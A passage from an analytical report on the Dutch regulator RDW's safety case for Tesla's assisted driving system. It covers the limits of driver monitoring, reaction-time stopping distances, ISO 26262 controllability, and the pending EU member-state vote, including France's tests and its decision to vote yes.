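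Driver monitoring is meant to prevent this loss of attention, and RDW's safety claim depends on it. Monitoring can stop someone from reading a newspaper, but a driver can still look at the road while thinking about something else. ETSC accepts that monitoring reduces the problem without eliminating it. If the monitor uses a trained network to interpret the driver's face, that network needs its own evidence.

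Even an attentive driver may have too little time to intervene. At 50 km/h, a driver who is steering the car themselves and takes one second to react needs 26 metres to stop, 14 before braking and 12 while braking. If the driver first waits a second to see whether the car will brake, the total is 40 metres. Someone who steps out 30 metres ahead would be safe only if the driver didn't wait.

ISO 26262 deals with the same question through its controllability score, and hands-off driving could justify a stricter score than the C1 given to SMIRK's failure to detect a pedestrian. Analysts of an early design often have to guess controllability. RDW, however, had finished cars for more than a year and could have measured it with ordinary drivers, though it has not said whether it did.

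The cars already on Dutch roads could provide much of the missing evidence. If Tesla's monthly reports recorded how often drivers corrected a dangerous error and how long they took, RDW could estimate both factors and see whether drivers' attention declines after weeks of use. From collision counts alone, RDW cannot tell whether a low number is due to a good network or careful drivers.

### The vote of the member states

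The EU committee first discussed the Dutch request on 5 May, and by 4 December the member states had not voted. After two meetings ended without a vote, the committee had postponed the next one from 1 December to 15 December, according to Grassi in *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre*. The Commission also confirmed before the meeting that the system needed further safety-related changes to receive EU-wide approval, as Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

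By then, Tesla had lowered the speed margin, and an update that RDW approved on 16 November warns distracted drivers earlier during manoeuvres and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (Lautier, *Tesla FSD*). These changes respond to objections about speeding and attention, but they do not add public evidence about how often the system makes a dangerous error.

In July, French transport minister Philippe Tabarot declined to allow the system, partly because of speed limits and driver attention. His ministry then tested two cars supplied by Tesla on French roads, asked for changes, and announced on 4 December that France would vote yes, as Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) also reported. Doing its own tests was better than relying entirely on the Dutch work. But the ministry published neither its test protocol nor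 the changes it had requested, so other countries again can't examine the evidence behind the decision.

Twelve EU countries, including Belgium and Italy, allowed the system by early December, according to Entrevue's *Conduite assistée Tesla*. That is three short of the required 15, and a country that allows the system at home does not have to vote for it in Brussels. Estonia, for example, had not decided how to vote when it gave its national approval.
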